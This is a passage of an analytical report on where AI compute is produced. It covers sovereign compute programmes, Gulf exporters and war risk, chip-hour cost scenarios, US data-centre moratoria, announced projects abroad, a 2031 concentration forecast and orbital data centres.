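| Run sensitive or urgent services at home | Secrecy, reliability and short delays | Needs secure sites and a forecast of demand |
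| Run all inference at home | Protects the whole economy from being cut off | Costs more, and the country still has to import chips and models |
| Train specialised models | Keeps military models and confidential data under national control | May need different chips from those used for inference |
| Train leading models | Independence from foreign developers | Needs enormous amounts of compute and scarce talent |

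Most of the national projects Leicht looked at planned for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. He thinks this is far too little to win a useful share of the world market, and he found few plans for using the chips. A government that buys chips before planning how to use them may end up renting them out in small batches, in competition with hyperscalers and Gulf states that have lower costs.

Leicht probably exaggerates how much more domestic production has to cost. If a 100-megawatt site is nearly as efficient as a gigawatt site, a medium-sized country can run its own site for a few per cent more, plus any difference in electricity prices. Idle capacity is a greater risk. A chip that is busy 35 per cent of the time instead of 70 costs twice as much per useful hour, and no electricity subsidy could make up for that. Many of the new Chinese data centres had this problem because they opened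 before they had customers.

Training leading models is the least realistic aim. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the hardware and energy cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion for a single run by 2027. But a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million to reproduce in 2026, so a determined government can have an older model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly distinguishes tasks for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the best available.

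Brookings (2026) argues that almost no country can be fully independent, because the chips, software and models come from different places. It treats sovereignty instead as a range of ways to keep some freedom to decide, and warns that governments can waste money on duplicate projects or use the idea as a cover for protectionism. Poorer countries also have little money to spare. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, recommends that they concentrate on using AI well.

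Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale* describes a growing market to meet this demand, in which American technology companies adapt their services for foreign governments and smaller local firms compete with them. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht doubts that the "sovereign" compute OpenAI offers gives buyers much independence. That compute may still be enough for a buyer who mainly wants a local site, and it adds to the country's compute production regardless of who controls it.

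Government programmes have so far been slow. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories". Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a year later construction had not begun on any of them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, by contrast, had gone from its first Nvidia chips to about 100,000 in six months. Europe's publicly known large AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

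Even successful domestic programmes would change world shares slowly. Ten countries with 300,000 H100-equivalents each would together have 3 million. That is 15 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, but only about 5 per cent a year later if world compute triples. Domestic programmes will matter more once growth in world compute slows.

### War and the Gulf as an exporter

The UAE is more ambitious and aims to sell compute to the rest of the world. Leicht calls a country that succeeds at this an "AI oil power". Such a country could earn steady rental income, and with a large enough share of the market it could raise world prices by holding back supply. It could also help countries that run short of compute, or threaten to take its chips to the other side in a conflict between the United States and China.

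Leicht thought in 2025 that the UAE might have about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and as many as 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world total. By comparison, a major oil power in the 2010s produced about 5 per cent of the world's oil. The UAE is probably well behind Leicht's projection. The 200 megawatts of capacity that Stargate UAE was due to open in 2026 would power roughly 77,000 GB200 chips, equivalent to fewer than 200,000 H100s.

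The war that began in early 2026 makes the plan riskier because it can delay construction. Closing the Strait of Hormuz to ships doesn't stop exports of compute as it does exports of oil, because compute leaves the Gulf by cable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE would fall from first to fourth in their ranking if the fighting delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half. Its 3.5 per cent lead over the United States would become a deficit of about 5 per cent, assuming that a delay costs a UAE site as much as an American one.

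Missiles and drones are a further danger, because a data centre is large, easy to find and impossible to move. A 100-megawatt site costs about $3.8 billion to install. At an assumed 1 per cent chance of destruction each year, an insurer would have to charge at least $38 million a year to cover the expected loss. That is about 4 per cent of the site's yearly cost, and slightly more than the site would save if the price of electricity halved. Lenders may also ask for a higher return. An increase from 6 to 8 per cent would add about six cents, or another 4 per cent, to the cost of each chip-hour.

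Customers have to consider the risk of interruption as well as the price. A war could put every data centre in a Gulf cloud region out of action at once, so a customer that needs uninterrupted service would have to pay for spare capacity outside the Gulf. Training is less exposed, because a developer can save copies of a half-trained model elsewhere and continue at another site, although it might not find enough chips to do so while they are scarce.

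## What changes as the compute market matures

In a mature market, buyers can get all the chips they want, demand grows at an ordinary rate and sellers compete on price. The AI compute market is still far from this. Once the shortage ends, opening a data centre early will be worth less and costs will matter more. If hardware also becomes much cheaper, electricity could grow from about 8 per cent of the cost of compute to 30 or 40 per cent, which would draw production towards places with cheap power. But companies have already paid for buildings and grid connections, mostly in the United States, and these would keep much of the production where it is.

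### When speed is worth less

In the Carnegie model, a US data centre that opens a year late loses $543 million of value, mainly because chips earn so much. In a mature market, competition would push prices down until a new site earned only the return its investors require. A company that finished a 100-megawatt building a year late, and had not yet bought the chips, would then lose about a year's return on the $1.2 billion it spent on land, buildings and utilities, which is $72 million at 6 per cent. Doubling the price of electricity would still cost it about $441 million, so expensive power would still put Germany at a disadvantage, while slow construction would hardly matter.

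AI developers would also have more reason to compare prices. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have gross margins of 30 to 40 per cent, according to Arnold, so most of their revenue goes to serving customers. For now they often have to accept whatever capacity they can get.

The shortage shows little sign of ending. AI companies are taking new capacity as soon as builders finish it, Cawley reported in late November (*AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, 2026). Even the ageing H100 rents for more than it did in 2025.

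Memory is one of the bottlenecks. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, according to the International Energy Agency report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). Nvidia's leading systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory per chip package in 2023 and should have over 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of fast memory takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027.

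### A chip-hour with cheap hardware

The earlier calculation spread $40,000 of capital over four years, which came to $1.14 an hour, and added 10.5 cents for power. Suppose instead that a chip costs $10,000 to install and runs for eight years, or 70,080 hours:

capital: $10,000 / 70,080 = $0.143

power: 1.4 × $0.075 = $0.105

total: $0.248

In this scenario, power is about 42 per cent of the cost, so halving its price saves about 21 per cent. This is not a forecast, as hardware may never become that cheap. Including interest weakens the effect a little. If investors require a return of 6 per cent a year, capital costs 18 cents an hour, power's share is 36 per cent, and halving the price of power saves 18 per cent.

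Savings of this size could change where companies build. Excluding interest, a site with half-price power would keep its advantage until distance and borders added 27 per cent to the buyer's cost. At today's hardware prices, that threshold is 4.4 per cent. A sovereignty premium of 20 per cent would therefore no longer cancel the benefit of cheap electricity. The economics of compute would be closer to those of Bitcoin mining, which has spread to Paraguay, Ethiopia and other places with spare power.

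The scenario's weak point is that the $10,000 has to cover the building as well. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utilities cost $12 per watt of computing equipment, or roughly $15,000 for a chip like the H100. But buildings last longer than chips, and $15,000 spread over fifteen years is 11.4 cents an hour. If the chip, server and network fall in price from $25,000 to $6,250 and last eight years, they add 8.9 cents. Power adds 10.5 cents, bringing the total to 30.8 cents. Power is then 34 per cent of the cost and halving its price saves 17 per cent, so the result holds up fairly well even if construction gets no cheaper.

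### Chip margins and useful lives

Chips could become cheaper simply because their designers earn less on them. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent in its 2025 financial year, so a chip it sold for $25,000 cost around $6,250 to make. Its rival AMD had an overall margin of about 50 per cent. If competition cut Nvidia's margin to that level, the same chip would sell for $12,500. The table assumes that $25,000 of the original $40,000 goes to Nvidia.

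| Scenario | Capital per hour | Power's share of cost | Saving from half-price power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 over four years | $1.142 | 8% | 4% |
| $27,500 over four years (Nvidia's margin falls to 50%) | $0.785 | 12% | 6% |
| $27,500 over six years | $0.523 | 17% | 8% |
| $20,000 over eight years | $0.285 | 27% | 13% |
| $10,000 over eight years | $0.143 | 42% | 21% |

Lower margins alone can't bring the cost down to $10,000. Even if Nvidia sold its chips at cost, each one would still cost about $21,000 to install. The rest of the drop would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, servers and buildings.

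Cheap electricity attracts data centres only if it is a large part of their costs, and its share is not growing yet. Bank of America expects IT equipment to take an even larger share of a data centre's capital cost with Nvidia's next generation of chips. Spencer and Singh put the cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. Compute itself is still getting cheaper because newer chips do more work per kilowatt.

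The evidence on how long servers stay useful is mixed. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over six years in their accounts. Amazon did too, but in 2025 it cut this to five years for some servers because AI hardware was improving so quickly. These are accounting estimates, and owners can run chips for longer or scrap them sooner.

An owner gains by running an old chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and still rents for far more than its electricity costs, so it could remain profitable for years. But it also takes up part of a scarce grid connection. At recent prices, 100 megawatts would earn about $196,000 an hour running H100s and $385,000 running GB200s. An owner with no spare power therefore has good reason to replace working chips when newer ones become available. Chips will probably stay in use for eight years only if power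 connections become easier to get or each new generation improves less on the one before.

The contracts are shorter than that. Hyperscalers signed leases worth more than $100 billion with smaller cloud companies in the six months to March 2026, and most run for five years, according to Arnold. From 2031 the owners of these sites will need new customers, and prices may be much lower by then.

### What pushes new sites outward

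Full grids are already pushing companies away from the older data-centre markets. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by 2030 data centres in Ireland could use nearly half as much electricity as the country can generate, compared with less than a tenth in Texas. Moving abroad doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Alberta in Canada tried to attract data centres, it received connection requests for 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, so the grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts.

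Local opposition has become a second obstacle in the United States, where residents worry about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. At least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). If the $130 billion includes chips, it would buy around 3.4 gigawatts of capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same quarter.

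New York introduced the first statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July 2026. The governor's order pauses environmental permits for new data centres that need at least 50 megawatts, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. At the time, large projects in the state were waiting for more than 12 gigawatts of grid connections (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). In early December, Dalban reported that a stricter law was on its way to the governor (*New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, 2026). Lawmakers proposed moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

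*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters sided with opponents of data centres in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November, favouring tighter controls. A week after the election, Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers", although nobody had applied to build one there. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026), but governors and state lawmakers elsewhere were hesitant to follow New York.

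So far these measures seem to be moving data centres within the United States more than driving them out. Most bans are in metropolitan areas, while developers are increasingly choosing rural ones (Tilton, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, 2026). Texas and the Midwest had 33 per cent of American hyperscale capacity at the end of 2025 but account for 53 per cent of planned additions (Synergy Research Group, *U.S. Hyperscale Investment Shifts Decisively Inland*, 2026).

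Local limits have also pushed Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore down the rankings of hyperscale markets, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center* (2026). Five of the twenty largest hyperscale markets are now outside the United States, down from seven two years ago.

Larger losses are possible if the opposition spreads to state governments. The trade site Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts of planned capacity in seven states, more than half of it in Texas, could slip past 2030 or be cancelled, and suggests India as an alternative for some of the work. But Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts only about 45 gigawatts of firm plans in the whole United States, so much of the capacity that Compute Forecast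 considers at risk must be speculative, and developers might never have built it anyway. Projects already under construction face much less risk. Synergy expects the United States to keep well over half of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds for the next five years.

### Announced and built capacity abroad

Developers have announced some very large data centres in other countries. The table adds up the largest projects listed by Europe 2031, a group that wrote a scenario about Europe's future in AI.

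| Country | Announced capacity of the largest projects |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts |
| India | 5 gigawatts |
| South Korea | 4 gigawatts |
| Canada | 3.6 gigawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 gigawatts |
| Brazil | 2.5 gigawatts |

These projects total almost 24 gigawatts, equal to more than half of the world's current AI capacity. But announcing a project commits a developer to very little. At least two of the projects, one in India and one in Saudi Arabia, are based on memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding.

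Much less is under construction outside the Americas, which had about three quarters of the capacity being built in September 2025. By Arnold's figures, the average project was about 55 megawatts in the Americas and 11 megawatts elsewhere, so many of the projects elsewhere were probably ordinary data centres. These figures are over a year old, and some of the large projects outside the Americas have since broken ground.

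Planned gigawatt-scale sites in the Middle East add up to about ten times the region's existing data-centre capacity. The European Union's planned additions are 2.3 times its current capacity, and Southeast Asia has proposals for more than 6 gigawatts. Spencer and Singh say most gigawatt-scale projects worldwide are at a very early stage. Some are larger than their host country's total existing capacity, so delaying or cancelling a single one could completely change that country's share.

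American plans also slip. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a report by the data company Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Connect CRE's *Gap Widens Between Data Center Announcements, Actual Construction* reports that the market analysts DC Byte found a growing gap between the two in every major region. Announced capacity should therefore be discounted everywhere, but by more in countries where nobody has completed a gigawatt site.

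### Why the concentration could last

A company that replaces the chips in an existing building doesn't have to pay for the building again. This advantage grows as hardware gets cheaper. In the scenario where construction costs stay the same, the building accounts for 11.4 of the 30.8 cents that a chip-hour costs at a new site. A company could install new chips at an existing American site and sell compute for 19.4 cents per chip-hour. At a new site abroad, it would have to charge 25.6 cents with half-price electricity, and 20.3 cents even with free electricity.

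However, the owner may have to spend a lot to refit the building. A rack of Nvidia's 2020 chips drew about 13 kilowatts, a current one draws 130, and the company has announced racks that will draw 600. Older halls lack the cooling and wiring for these newer racks. If refitting cost half as much as a new building, compute from the old site would cost 25.1 cents, about the same as from the new site with half-price power. The grid connection would still be useful either way, and it is often the hardest part to replace.

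Existing buildings keep production where it is, but only up to their capacity. When world demand grows, companies need new sites, which can be in other countries, so a country's share can change quickly while the market is growing fast. Suppose the United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute, but companies put only half of their additional compute there. If total compute grows 2.2-fold in a year, the American share falls to 60 per cent. If it grows 1.25-fold, the share falls only to about 68 per cent, or 65 if companies also replace an eighth of their old chips and put half of the replacements elsewhere. Countries that want a larger share therefore have a better chance during the boom than after it, although according to Vernon's product-cycle theory, production spreads once a product is mature.

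A sudden end to the boom would favour existing sites even more. Spencer and Singh expect the largest companies' investment in 2026 to take nearly all the cash their businesses generate, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. If investors lost confidence or demand fell short, the world could have too many chips. Their owners would keep running them at any price above the cost of power and staff, which might be 15 cents an hour for an H100. A newcomer that had to buy chips at today's prices would need about $1.25 an hour. Since most of the chips are in the United States, a glut would make it very hard to start producing compute elsewhere until the old chips wore out or became obsolete.

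The market may also not settle for a long time. The IEA found that the main AI companies tripled their users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year. Electricity use has more room to exceed the agency's forecast after 2030, when factories and grids should have caught up with some of today's orders. If demand keeps exceeding supply, speed will stay valuable and the present leaders will keep much of their advantage.

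Agglomeration may also keep data centres where they are. Spencer and Singh define a cluster as data centres with at least 500 megawatts in total within 100 kilometres. About 60 per cent of the world's capacity is in clusters now, and the share will exceed 70 per cent if companies build everything they have announced. Around 65 per cent of the capacity under construction is in existing clusters. AI sites have more freedom over location than ordinary data centres, but 19 of 21 very large AI sites in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people.

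Some AI campuses now exceed 500 megawatts on their own, so compute clusters would grow even if companies gained nothing from being near one another. Their growth is therefore weaker evidence of agglomeration than it seems. Spencer and Singh also expect developing countries to get their first clusters, so capacity could gather in clusters while countries' shares of it become more equal.

### The April 2026 siting study

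Chen and colleagues also concluded that AI data centres are more clustered than earlier ones. They argue that companies used to spread their data centres to be near users, but build AI sites where there is plenty of power, good fibre and a stable government. They project that North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region will have more than 90 per cent of the leading companies' AI capacity. Fewer than ten American states and foreign countries would account for nearly two thirds of the electricity demand in 2030.

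The method is unusual. The researchers gathered company reports, policy documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, infer where six American companies were likely to expand. A place got a higher probability if the documents were relevant to it and had a positive tone:

probability of place *i* = (tone<sub>i</sub> × relevance<sub>i</sub>) / sum of (tone × relevance) over all places

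Two places with equal relevance but tone scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would thus get probabilities of two thirds and one third. The tone score can range from −1 to 1, so the formula, taken literally, could give a place with bad press a negative probability.

The larger problem is that the study measures how companies and journalists write about places, and they write most about places that already have data centres. This could make the clusters on the map look denser than they are. The 90 per cent figure is also less striking than it sounds, because the three regions include nearly all of the world's largest economies. Construction data are better evidence and support a milder version of the same conclusion.

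### A forecast for 2031

Europe 2031 forecast in June 2026 that China would have about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2031, Europe about 5 per cent and other countries about 11 per cent, leaving about 69 per cent for the United States. With those shares, the concentration index would be about 5,000, or 5,130 if Europe and the other countries each counted as one producer. Estimates for today range from 5,300 to 5,900.

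The forecasters used a different method for each region. For Europe, they added up the capacity of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts, which gave almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, over a third of it in France. For China, they used an assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For the other countries, they relied largely on the announced projects in the table above. They assigned the remaining share to the United States.

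In a separate estimate, the world's AI compute grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. The supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines limits this growth. There should be about 700 of these machines by 2031, and if half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough for 390 to 430 gigawatts.

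The apparent decline in concentration comes mostly from counting in gigawatts, which overstates China's share. A gigawatt in China now does only about 40 per cent as much work as one elsewhere, according to the group's figures. If that ratio holds in 2031, China's share of computing power will be about 7 per cent and the American share about 76 per cent. The index would then be around 5,800, so the forecast does not really predict that compute will spread.

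The 11 per cent for other countries may also be too high. It amounts to about 41 gigawatts, so even if developers finished every project in the table, another 17 gigawatts would have to come from projects not listed there. The European figure likewise assumes that companies will complete most of what they have announced.

The IEA expects much slower growth than Europe 2031 projects. Europe 2031's total implies about 300 gigawatts in 2030, which would use 2,600 terawatt-hours a year if it ran day and night. The IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres (Spencer and Singh). Chips don't always run at full power, but that explains only part of the difference. If the IEA is right, growth in new capacity could slow to an ordinary rate several years earlier, leaving other countries less time to gain a larger share.

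The forecasters also considered a scenario in which Europe tries much harder. Its share would reach 15 per cent in 2031, with most of the gain coming from the United States, whose share would fall to about 60 per cent. The index would be around 4,000. That is a large change for one policy programme, and Europe would have to start at once, because big sites take years to build and the extra capacity would open only in 2030 and 2031.

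### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid power grids and neighbours by putting AI chips on satellites, where solar panels can work almost without interruption. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Its researchers estimated that launching and running such satellites could cost about as much as the electricity for a data centre on the ground if launch prices fell to $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

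Whether computing moves into orbit depends mostly on launch costs. Suppose a satellite weighs 25 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. At $1,500 a kilogram, roughly the price of a launch on the cheapest large rockets so far, launching it costs $37,500 per kilowatt, about as much as a complete data centre on the ground. At $200 a kilogram, the launch costs $5,000 per kilowatt, less than the $12,000 that land, buildings and utilities cost on Earth, but the owner still has to pay for the satellite. The chips also have to survive radiation and shed their heat through large radiators, and they are hard to repair. Free sunlight would save only about 8 per cent of the cost of compute at today's hardware prices.

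Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to have much effect on countries' shares before the mid-2030s. Even if they become competitive, they may not spread production. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and an American company, SpaceX, launches most of the world's satellites.
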